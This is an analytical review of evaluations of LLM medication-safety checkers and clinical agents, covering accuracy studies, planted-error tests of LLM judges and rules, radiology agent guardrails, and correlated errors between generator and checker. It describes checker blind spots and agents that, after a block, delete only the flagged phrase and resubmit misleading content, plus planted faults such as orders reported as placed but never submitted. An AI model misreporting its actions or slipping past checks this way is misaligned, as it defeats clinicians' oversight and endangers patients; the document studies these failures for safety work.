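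The researchers looked for an answer key that needed no clinician. In the NHS records, some medication reviews carry a code for a problem found and others a code for no problem. If the codes were reliable, medicines should change more often after reviews that found a problem. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines had changed after those reviews and 30.2% after the others, so the codes could not serve as an answer key.

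The team estimated that if the model reviewed every adult, it would flag 46.3% of them, and about 90% of those flags would be correct. In a region of 2.1 million adults, someone would have to follow up nearly a million patients. The eight written rules together flagged about 0.14% of adults at any given moment. It seems more likely that the study's threshold for "needs a change" was low, or that anchoring inflated the count, than that two adults in five really need a change to their treatment. A hospital that wanted to check only new recommendations would need a much narrower prompt.

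### Pharmacists working with an LLM

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared an LLM alone, pharmacists alone, and pharmacists who could see the LLM's output. They wrote 40 complex cases from 16 specialties, containing 91 prescribing errors based on incidents that pharmacists at a Singapore hospital had reported. A panel of senior pharmacists and doctors decided the right answers. Six pharmacists took part, four of whom had no more than five years' experience. Each reviewed one set of cases with the LLM's help and a different set without it.

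The LLM was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that had outperformed four others in a preliminary round. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the drug and the problem, proposed an acceptable action, and created no significant new risk. This standard is close to the third level of the NHS grading, so these scores aren't comparable with the 100%.

| | Pharmacist alone | LLM alone | Pharmacist with LLM |
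|---|---|---|---|
| Errors handled correctly | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Share of reported problems that were real | 52% | 35% | 57% |
| Serious errors caught | About 44% | 52% | 66% |

The 44% is calculated from Ong and colleagues' statement that pharmacists caught 1.5 times as many serious errors with the LLM as without it. Only 29 of the 91 errors were serious.

The combination of pharmacist and LLM did best on every measure, which makes sense if the two notice different things and the pharmacist can reject the LLM's bad suggestions. But the differences in accuracy between the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If the arms were equally good, more than a third of such studies would still show differences at least this large. With only six pharmacists, the study could also easily have missed a real benefit.

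The LLM seemed to make pharmacists worse on dosing errors, since their accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when they could see its output. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between countries and hospitals, and that Claude hadn't been trained on carefully selected or up-to-date dosing guidelines. Giving Claude the hospital's own drug guides through retrieval didn't improve its overall accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%, although retrieval did help the other four models.

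A newer study found a much larger benefit. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 213 real outpatient prescriptions from a hospital in Shanghai. Two senior pharmacists who hadn't seen any of the test results judged 62 of them inappropriate, and a third settled disagreements. The checker was Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model running on the hospital's own server. It looked up each drug's package insert by drug code rather than by similarity search.

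| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Junior pharmacist alone | 55% | 94.0% |
| LLM alone | 100% | 90.1% |
| Junior pharmacist with LLM | 98% | 96.7% |

The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the LLM's 15 false alarms and accepted the other 5. They also dismissed one correct warning. Average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12, not counting the time the model took to prepare its output.

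None of the 213 prescriptions contained a confirmed contraindication or a significant drug interaction, so the test couldn't measure how well the model detects them. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, a drug didn't match the recorded diagnosis, and the rest of the errors were wrong doses and duplicates. The model also never saw allergies, kidney function or earlier medicines, so it couldn't have checked for most contraindications. Once it had the package inserts, 10 false statements remained, 8 of them invented claims about interactions.

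The high rate of inappropriate prescriptions (29%) also makes the warnings look more reliable. Liu and colleagues calculate that if the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 80% of its warnings would be correct at that rate, but only 53% if one prescription in ten were inappropriate and 35% if one in twenty were.

### Checking an LLM against a commercial database

Expert reviewers are expensive, so many researchers compare an LLM with a commercial interaction checker instead. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with the checker UpToDate for 101 intensive-care patients at a Turkish hospital in September 2025. They gave ChatGPT-5 each patient's list of medicines and asked only for serious interactions. UpToDate's most serious grades are D (consider changing treatment)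 and X (avoid the combination).

ChatGPT-5 produced 726 alerts, about seven per patient. UpToDate graded the same pairs of drugs as follows.

| UpToDate's grade | ChatGPT-5 alerts |
|---|---|
| X: avoid | 21 |
| D: consider changing treatment | 59 |
| C: monitor | 262 |
| B: no action needed | 35 |
| No interaction listed | 349 |

Only 80 of the 726 alerts (11%) concerned an interaction that was serious by UpToDate's standard. All 17 patients who had no serious interaction by that standard still got at least one alert. Despite the number of alerts, ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate graded D.

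The paper's headline figures, a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%, measure whether ChatGPT-5 and UpToDate agreed on the grade of an interaction, not whether ChatGPT-5 detected one. They come from 84 patients who had a serious interaction, with grade D treated as a positive result and X as a negative one. The sensitivity and the positive predictive value also appear to be swapped. UpToDate assigned D to 54 of these patients and ChatGPT-5 agreed on 44, which gives a sensitivity of 81.5%, but the paper reports that figure as the positive predictive value. The patient counts conflict as well, since the median number of UpToDate interactions was zero although 84 of the 101 patients supposedly had a serious one. The paper's table of alerts is more useful than these headline figures.

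*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar database, Lexidrug, but had three specialist pharmacists review every case. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B on three tasks with 250 cases each.

| Task | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a stated severity grade for two drugs is right | 50–61% | 50% |
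| Choose which of two drugs interacts with a third | 82–87% | 50% |
| Find the one interacting pair among four to six drugs | 69–80% | 7–17% |

In the last task, the models missed 20% to 26% of the drug pairs that patients should never take together, according to the paper's detailed results, though its discussion gives 24% to 30%. One missed interaction was between trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and the diuretic spironolactone, which both raise potassium. The models also judged severity inconsistently, getting only 31% to 43% of the statements right in all nine runs.

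These models are small or old. Every case in the second and third tasks contained exactly one interaction, so those tasks couldn't test for false alarms on safe medicine lists.

### What agreement with a database proves

An LLM that reproduces a database's warnings has learned much of what the database contains, but a hospital that already has the database gains little from a slower, less consistent copy. Blotske and colleagues note that commercial software finds 100% of the interactions in its own database. That result is almost guaranteed, and it doesn't measure how many real dangers the database leaves out.

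The 349 ChatGPT-5 alerts with no matching entry in UpToDate are harder to interpret. They could be inventions, trivial effects that UpToDate's editors left out on purpose, or real interactions that UpToDate is missing. Ceylan and colleagues didn't ask experts to sort them, and they describe UpToDate as a comparator rather than a gold standard.

An LLM's measured accuracy can depend more on the database used to score it than on the quality of the model. Micromedex grades far more blood-thinner interactions as major than Lexicomp does, so an LLM that copied Micromedex perfectly would look badly miscalibrated if researchers scored it against Lexicomp.

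Expert judgement gives better evidence than UpToDate's grading, and ChatGPT-5 over-warned by that standard too. Ceylan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tayeb and colleagues, in which experienced oral surgeons set the answers for 500 dental cases. ChatGPT-5 caught 98.0% of the interactions that called for a change in treatment, but it also raised many false alarms, with a specificity of 56.7%. The high sensitivity suggests that the model may do better on a focused dental case than on an intensive-care drug list, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

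Neither a database nor an LLM can determine from a list of drugs alone whether an interaction matters for a particular patient. ChatGPT-5 was given no doses, kidney results or diagnoses, which probably explains some of its alerts.

### Comparing the studies

In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, Huang, Sun and Liu (2026) tested five chatbots, including newer models, in April 2026 on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The prescriptions contained 270 known problems, and a model got credit only if it named the problem and gave the right reason. Kimi K2 found 70.4% of them and DeepSeek 64.8%. ChatGPT came last with 45.2%, but the version tested was GPT-4o-mini, so its score doesn't indicate how well OpenAI's current models would perform.

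The models detected 52% to 82% of the 44 contraindications and 30% to 73% of the 33 interactions. Huang and colleagues didn't score false alarms, so a model could have raised its score by listing every possible problem.

| Study | Task | Who or what set the right answer | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normand and colleagues | Review all of a patient's medicines | One clinician who saw the output | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 100% sensitivity; 46.9% fully correct |
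| Ong and colleagues | Find and correct errors in written cases | Panel of pharmacists and doctors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 51% alone; 61% with a pharmacist |
| Liu and colleagues | Flag inappropriate prescriptions | Pharmacists who hadn't seen the output | Qwen3-14B (2025) | 100% sensitivity; 90.1% specificity |
| Ceylan and colleagues | List serious interactions | UpToDate | ChatGPT-5 (September 2025) | 11% of alerts matched a serious interaction |
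| Blotske and colleagues | Find the interacting pair in a short list | Lexidrug, reviewed by three pharmacists | Three small or older models | 69–80% correct |
| Huang and colleagues | Name each problem and the reason | Competition answer key | Five chatbots (April 2026) | 45–70% of problems found |

Sensitivity was perfect in the two studies where the model only had to flag the patient or prescription. Scores were between 45% and 70% when it had to name each problem and explain or correct it. Model date is a poor predictor of scores compared with the task. Qwen3-14B is far smaller than the models behind most of the chatbots in the Chinese competition test, but its main reported score is higher because its task was easier.

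Stronger models would probably do better on all of these tasks. When Normand and colleagues ran other models on the NHS patients and had an LLM score the results, gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.46 out of 1, the smaller gpt-oss-20b 0.33, and the medically trained MedGemma-27B 0.24. General ability seemed to matter more than medical training. It is less clear how much of the contextual problem would remain, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still misjudged patients in Chen and colleagues' RxEval test even when the relevant facts were in the record.

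### Why a flag is easier than a remedy

A checker with the same underlying skill can score almost perfectly at one level and poorly at another, partly because each successive level requires it to get more right. Suppose a patient has three problems and a checker identifies each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It has a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of finding at least one, and so flagging the patient, but a 51% chance (0.8³) of finding all three. If it then proposes the right action 60% of the time, its whole answer is right for 31% of such patients. The inputs are invented, but the resulting percentages are close to the NHS results of 100%, 59% and 34%.

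Fixing a medication problem also takes more information than flagging it. Software can flag the conflict between verapamil and heart failure from just two entries in the record. Deciding what to do about it requires knowing why the patient takes the drug, who prescribed it, what could replace it and how quickly it can safely be stopped. Coded records often contain none of this.

A conflict between two drugs can also usually be resolved in more than one way, and the patient's record may not show which way is safe. Stopping either naproxen or warfarin would end the interaction for the 74-year-old woman in the example, but stopping warfarin could lead to a stroke if she takes it for atrial fibrillation. A checker that only flags the new prescription doesn't have to make that choice. If it also rewrites the treatment plan, a pharmacist or doctor should approve the new version before anyone acts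 on it.

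## What do planted errors show about the checkers?

LLM checkers can tell faulty work from correct work fairly well when they can read the patient's record, but not at all when they see only the final answer. Rules catch different faults than LLM checkers do, and in a November 2026 test the two together caught 97% of planted errors. Checkers do much worse on the errors that LLMs make on their own.

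A planted error is a known fault that researchers put into a correct case, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether the recommendation was wrong. That decision was a weak point of the NHS study, where one clinician graded the output after reading it.

### How the method works

Suppose a correct plan for the 74-year-old woman in the example gives her acetaminophen for her back pain. A researcher copies the plan, changes the drug to naproxen, and runs the checker on each version separately. If the checker flags both versions, the flag on the faulty one is no evidence that it detected the naproxen.

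The score, called paired discrimination (Δ), is

Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*

where *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the checker flags only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the original. This is the same as the share of faulty copies flagged minus the share of originals flagged. Here are three invented checkers, each tested on 20 pairs.

| Checker | Faulty copies flagged | Originals flagged | Sensitivity | Δ |
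|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Usually spots the fault | 16 | 2 | 80% | 0.70 |

Some checkers flag nearly everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the work of a simulated customer-support agent and tested five checkers on it. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the highest sensitivity of the five, flagging 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 of the correct ones, so its Δ was about zero.

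### Eight kinds of fault in a simulated hospital

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same method on clinical agents, which are LLMs that look things up and place orders in a record system. Two agents attempted 315 tasks, such as checking a patient's magnesium level and ordering a replacement dose if it was low. Most of the tasks came from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record with 100 de-identified patients.

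Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs by keeping those that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of written rules, and adding scripted runs where the agents had produced too few good ones. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted fault. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to test whether the checkers reacted to any change, not just to faults.

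Six open-weight LLMs acted as checkers, none among the strongest now available. The table compares the rules with the LLMs' majority verdict.

| Planted fault | Copies | Caught by rules | Caught by most LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit, such as mg instead of mEq | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
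| Order placed without the required laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported as placed but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| **All faults** | **416** | **71%** | **87%** |

Using the rules and the LLMs together raised the share of faults caught to 97%. For seven of the eight fault types, either the rules or the LLMs caught every copy, so the faults that both missed must all have been misreported values, about 12 of the 60 copies with that fault.

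The overall percentages depend on how many faults of each type the researcher plants. The rules caught none of the 60 copies with wrong codes, presumably because no rule compared the code with the request. Excluding those copies would raise the rules' overall catch rate to 83%.

The rules also had two advantages. They could not raise a false alarm on any original, because a run counted as correct only if it passed them, and they were designed to check several of the things that the planted faults broke, including patient identity, doses and required laboratory tests. A hospital's rules would probably do worse, because their author wouldn't know which faults to expect.

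The benchmark's grader, which compares each run with a reference answer, caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. An agent that orders potassium without looking up the patient's level can still order the right amount by luck, and a grader that checks only the order will pass the run.

The study covers only part of what a contraindication checker does. None of its eight types of planted error involves an allergy, an interaction between two drugs or an implant. The closest to contraindications are the dose errors and the two types that involve laboratory results.

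### What the checker needs to see

About three-quarters of the faults left the agent's final answer unchanged. In those pairs, a checker that reads only the task and the answer receives identical text for both versions, so it can't do better than chance. Ghafouri tested how much each extra kind of information helped. In this table, the instruction was always to examine each step.

| Information given to the LLM checkers | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
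|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus what the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When told to judge the whole run, checkers that saw only the answer flagged 56% of correct runs. They also did no better when the fault changed the answer. A false potassium level looks as plausible as the true one to a checker that can't look up the real value.

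Data from the patient's record made the biggest difference to false alarms, reducing them from 39% to 7%. Without it, the checkers seem to have treated anything they couldn't confirm as suspect. A hospital that gave its checker only the generator's recommendation, to save money or protect privacy, could expect many false alarms.

The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because it repeated the false value as though it were established. Changing the instructions changed Δ by at most 0.10, much less than changing the information did.

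Some misses occurred even though the LLM had the information it needed. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which an LLM had passed a faulty run, and in nine of them the LLM's explanation described the reported value as contradicting the record. Lingshu-32B made a similar mistake with tramadol, identifying the right answer and then giving the wrong one. Software could catch some of these cases by having the LLM list contradictions first and then applying a fixed rule to the list.

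### The missed overdoses

Nine of the planted errors were tenfold overdoses of potassium or magnesium, which can stop the heart. Five of the LLMs flagged all nine. MedGemma 27B, which Google tuned on medical data, missed four. Gemma 3 27B, its general-purpose counterpart, missed none and did better overall (Δ of 0.81 versus 0.73).

This result is a warning against choosing a checker because it has "Med" in its name, but it doesn't show that medical tuning makes checkers worse in general. With only nine cases, MedGemma's true miss rate for such overdoses could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order when the same two models looked for factual errors in long medical answers. MedGemma found 16.3% of the errors and Gemma 3 found 8.1%. A simple dose limit would have caught all nine overdoses,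 and the rules in Ghafouri's study did catch them.

### Most warnings are false when faults are rare

More than two-thirds of the cases in the main comparison were faulty, a far higher share than in normal practice. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest LLM's warnings would be correct, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty.

If 1% of 10,000 runs are faulty, the checker catches about 85 of the 100 faulty runs. It also flags about 255 of the 9,900 correct runs, which is under 3% of them but three times the number of faulty runs it catches.

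The 1% figure is probably the more relevant one for a good generator. The safest system in NOHARM probably made a severe error other than an omission in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, though milder contraindicated recommendations would add to the count.

### Checkers at work in radiology

Planted errors stay where researchers put them, so these tests can't show whether the final result is any safer after a checker objects and an agent tries again. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* by letting agents make their own errors and counting how many got past the checkers.

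The study tested agents on documentation tasks, not on contraindications to scans. Agents had to summarise who had been told about a finding, draft the radiology section for a cancer meeting, or update the status of a follow-up scan. Three radiologists revised and approved 48 invented scenarios. For 43 of them, the team also made a second version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under each of three levels of protection, giving 1,638 episodes.

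| Protection | Episodes with a high-severity error | Actions blocked | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic system permissions | 19.4% | None | None |
| Permissions and 11 rules | 16.7% | 196 | 64% |
| Permissions, rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% | 595 | 68% |

Together, the rules and the LLM checker cut the rate of high-severity errors by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Rules alone cut it by 2.8 points, but that could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5.

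In one episode, a CT scan had found an unexpected clot in a patient's lungs, and nobody had recorded telling the patient's doctors. The previous day's chest X-ray report recorded a phone call about a different finding, fluid around the lung. The agent GLM-5.3 included that call in its summary of the CT, which could have led a reader to assume that the doctors knew about the clot. A rule blocked the summary because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

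However, a high-severity error remained at the end of 24% of the episodes with at least one justified block. Sometimes the agent deleted only the phrase that the checker had objected to and resubmitted the misleading content. A revision loop for drug recommendations could fail in the same way, for example if the generator removed the word "naproxen" but kept "continue the anti-inflammatory".

With full protection, there were 404 unnecessary blocks and roughly 34 fewer episodes with a high-severity error, or about 12 unnecessary blocks for each such episode avoided. The checks also stopped some milder errors. Half of the rules' unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any claim about a task's status unless someone had written a check for it. The agents could revise their work easily, and their success at the tasks didn't measurably fall. A doctor would be much less patient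 with the same blocks.

Even with full protection, 17.4% of the episodes that contained a misleading document ended in a high-severity error, and a larger checker model did not lower that rate. The agents had usually relied on the document, since 58% of the seriously wrong statements in those episodes cited it as their source. The rules could check that a source existed and belonged to the right patient, but not whether it was true. If an outside letter wrongly described the example patient's pacemaker as approved for MRI, similar rules would allow the scan.

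The choice of agent mattered more than the protection. With permissions only, the rate of high-severity errors ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. All the cases were invented and in German, so the rates don't apply directly to a working hospital.

### When a flag is wrong

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked the flags by hand and found that fewer than half were right, although researchers often treat every flag as an error caught.

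In their system, GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into single claims, compared them with passages from four European guidelines, and flagged contradictions. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the flagged claims, for up to three rounds. The team tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times. They then examined all 606 flags from the first round, and a doctor confirmed those they classed as real errors.

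| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Flags |
|---|---|
| A real error | 284 |
| A claim that agreed with the guideline | 235 |
| A claim that another source supported | 50 |
| A claim that matched a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Depending on the search method, 44.7% to 50.6% of the checker's flags were real errors. Counting every flag as an error would have given about twice as many errors as the checker really found.

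Wrong flags also led to new errors, because the generator may respond by changing a correct claim to a wrong one. Of the 49 real errors that the checker still flagged in the final answers, 17 (35%) had come from the correction process. A checker for drug recommendations could similarly cause a generator to replace a safe drug with an unsafe one, so it should compare each revision with the previous version before accepting the change.

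A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors that the doctor confirmed, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. These figures overstate the share of all errors that the system catches, because the 59 include only errors that it flagged at least once.

Masimov and colleagues report real errors in 1.7% of final answers, but that figure counts only errors the checker was still flagging at the end. To look for errors it had missed, the doctor reviewed 100 claims the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the 100, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 across the 1,920 answers. If each of those were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain an error. Most would be minor, like a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

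Detection was also weak when clinicians had marked the errors in advance. Huang, Dai and their co-authors used GPT-5.4 as the checker with the best of four search methods, and caught 25.6% of the faulty sentences in a set of answers about mental health and pregnancy that clinicians had double-checked. The same set-up caught 81.4% on SciFact, a collection of short scientific claims written by experts. The results differ partly because the library being searched usually contains the evidence for an expert-written claim, while an LLM can write something that no publication supports or refutes.

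### Omissions are harder to detect

Planted errors can include omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted errors in notes of medical consultations. They made 293 faulty notes by removing a fact that was in the transcript and 202 by adding or altering one.

Researchers measured how often each of eight LLM checker designs rated a faulty note below the correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. Asking explicitly whether anything important was missing helped a little, as did asking eight times and combining the answers, but no design could reliably pick out an incomplete note on its own.

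Reversing the check worked better. The software first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one is in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones, while another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Human reviewers may not share the software's particular weakness with omissions. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

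The same approach could extend a contraindication checker. For the example patient, the software could list what someone with new leg weakness needs, including urgent imaging of the spine, then look for each item in the generator's plan. Making that list is harder than listing facts from a transcript, because deciding what belongs on it takes medical judgement.

### Is the answer key right?

Planting an error in a note makes it clear what is wrong only if the original note was correct. Fox and colleagues had hoped to use notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations. They audited 98 of those notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these discrepancies may be reasonable choices by a doctor writing a short note. But a checker scored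 against such notes could be penalized for being correct, so the team repaired the notes before planting errors.

Planting an error can also fail. Only 71 of the researchers' 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note passed review, and the others often failed because the fact was still present somewhere else. A planted contraindication needs the same scrutiny, because swapping in naproxen is an error for the woman with a creatinine clearance of 28 but would only be a change of painkiller for a healthy 30-year-old.

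Planted errors may also differ from real ones. PharmGraph-Auditor, the hybrid checker from Zhu and colleagues, caught a much larger share of invented prescription errors than of the problems in real hospital records. A planted error is usually a single change to an otherwise sound plan, while an LLM's own mistake may come with a persuasive explanation and several related mistakes.

### How many cases are enough?

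Normand and colleagues reported no misses in 206 patients with a medication problem. A checker with a small miss rate could easily produce the same result. If it misses a share *p* of problems, the chance that it misses none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

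| Unsafe cases tested, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 206 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zero misses in 206 cases makes a miss rate above about 1.5% unlikely. The paper's interval, which uses a slightly stricter convention, goes up to 1.8%. A checker with a 1% miss rate would miss none of 206 cases about one time in eight, but it would let through about 1,000 of every 100,000 unsafe recommendations. The calculation accounts only for chance in which patients were chosen, not for errors in the clinician's grading.

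The first row applies to the overdoses. Five of the LLMs in Ghafouri's study flagged all nine, yet any one of them could plausibly miss a quarter of such overdoses in a larger test. Hospitals most need a low miss rate for rare and deadly errors, but these are the hardest to collect from real records, so planting them is the practical way to get thousands.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a large sample too. In Mohammadi's test, the best LLM checker flagged none of 100 correct runs, but that result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, all of the checker's warnings would be correct at a false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at 3.6%.

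### What regulators require

In the US, a 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software has to support a clinician's judgement rather than replace it. According to the training provider CITI Program, alerts about drug interactions and allergies typically meet this condition, though they must meet the others too. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A checker that blocks orders by itself would probably be harder to exempt. In the EU, AI medical devices must follow the existing device rules and, from 2 August 2028, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.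 Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* puts this deadline a year later than originally planned. The UK treats software with a medical purpose as a device if it meets the legal definition. The government's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) explains that manufacturers can self-certify low-risk devices, but medium- and high-risk devices need an independent assessment, and that since June 2025 manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. In September 2026 a national commission proposed staged approval for new AI models and continuous monitoring, according to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), but these proposals are not yet law.

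## Why do a checker and a generator make the same mistakes?

A checker and a generator often fail on the same cases because they learned from similar texts, read the same patient record and have difficulty with the same things. When the generator recommends something unsafe, the checker can pass it by making the same mistake. Choosing a checker from another company removes only some of these shared errors, since accurate models from different companies fail on the same cases far more often than they would by chance.

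### The arithmetic

Suppose a generator makes an unsafe recommendation in 10% of cases, and the checker would miss one in 10% of cases. If the checker's misses are independent of the generator's errors, an unsafe recommendation gets past the checker in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%.

If they are related, the overlap is larger. Let *p* be the generator's error rate, *q* the checker's blind-spot rate and P(both) the share of cases with both. The correlation *r* compares the actual overlap with the overlap that chance would produce:

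r = (P(both) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

It is 0 when the two are unrelated. When *p* and *q* are equal, it is 1 if the errors and blind spots always coincide. Rearranging the formula gives

P(both) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

When *p* and *q* are both 0.1, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 5.5% of all recommendations are unsafe and get through. Here is the same calculation for 10,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 are unsafe.

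| Correlation | Unsafe recommendations caught | Unsafe recommendations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 720 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 550 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

A hospital could easily underestimate how many unsafe recommendations will get through if it tests the checker on planted errors unrelated to the generator's weaknesses. It might measure a miss rate of 10% and expect 100 of 1,000 unsafe recommendations to get through. But if the checker's and generator's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the checker would miss 55% of the errors this generator makes.

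Correlation between errors multiplies the number of missed errors by more when errors are rare. If *p* and *q* are both 1%, the checker lets through 1 unsafe recommendation in 10,000 when errors are independent, but about 50 when their correlation is 0.5. Better models therefore reduce the total number of errors without eliminating the problem.

A checker with few blind spots limits how many unsafe recommendations get through, because the overlap can't be larger than *q*. If the generator errs in 10% of cases and the checker has a blind spot in 2%, at most 200 unsafe recommendations in 10,000 pass the check, and *r* can't exceed about 0.43.

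### Where shared errors come from

LLMs learn from much of the same text, including guidelines that doctors no longer follow. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) introduced a set of 512 medical questions on which the consensus had changed over time. All eight LLMs it tested relied on outdated knowledge. For the 74-year-old woman with the older pacemaker, a generator that had learned the old rule against MRI might never suggest the scan, and a checker that had learned the same rule would not flag the omission.

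Giving a model the current guideline does not ensure that it fully applies the guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the current guidelines for 1,709 revised recommendations. Every model recognised the revisions more often than it fully applied them, by 20.1 percentage points even in the strongest model. The small model Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully applied it in only 58.5%.

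An error in the patient's record can also make both programs fail. If nobody entered the woman's warfarin, the generator may recommend naproxen and the checker will find no interaction, even if the two are completely different kinds of software.

Suppose 5% of records lack a vital fact, and the generator and the checker both always err on those. On the other records, each errs 5.3% of the time, independently of the other, so each has a total error rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 recommendations, about 526 are then unsafe and get through, 500 of them because of the incomplete records. The correlation between the two programs' errors is 0.47, although they share only the record.

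A generator and a checker could make the same mistake if both read the same distracting sentence in a patient's notes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 LLMs 200 radiology questions, each with a short explanation from a clinician that supported the right answer. Adding one distracting sentence raised the average rate of high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%.

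The generator's explanation may also cause shared mistakes, because a checker that reads a confident argument for naproxen may accept its premises. In Ghafouri's planted-error test, showing the checkers the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting misreported values. The clinician who graded the NHS medication reviews also seemed inclined to agree with whatever the model had written.

Finally, a checker may rate text more highly when it resembles what the checker would have written. Unlike a gap in knowledge, this bias would also favour correct answers in a familiar style. That does no harm, but in a borderline case the bias could lead the checker to approve a wrong answer.

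The table gives a judgement about how far each cause would persist with another kind of checker.

| Cause | A different LLM as checker | A human as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or missing medical knowledge | Mostly remains, because training data overlap | Smaller if the person knows the current guideline |
| A missing or wrong fact in the record | Remains | Remains, unless the person asks the patient or finds another source |
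| A persuasive explanation | Remains | Remains |
| Preference for familiar output | Probably shrinks | Probably disappears, though fluent writing can still impress people |

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

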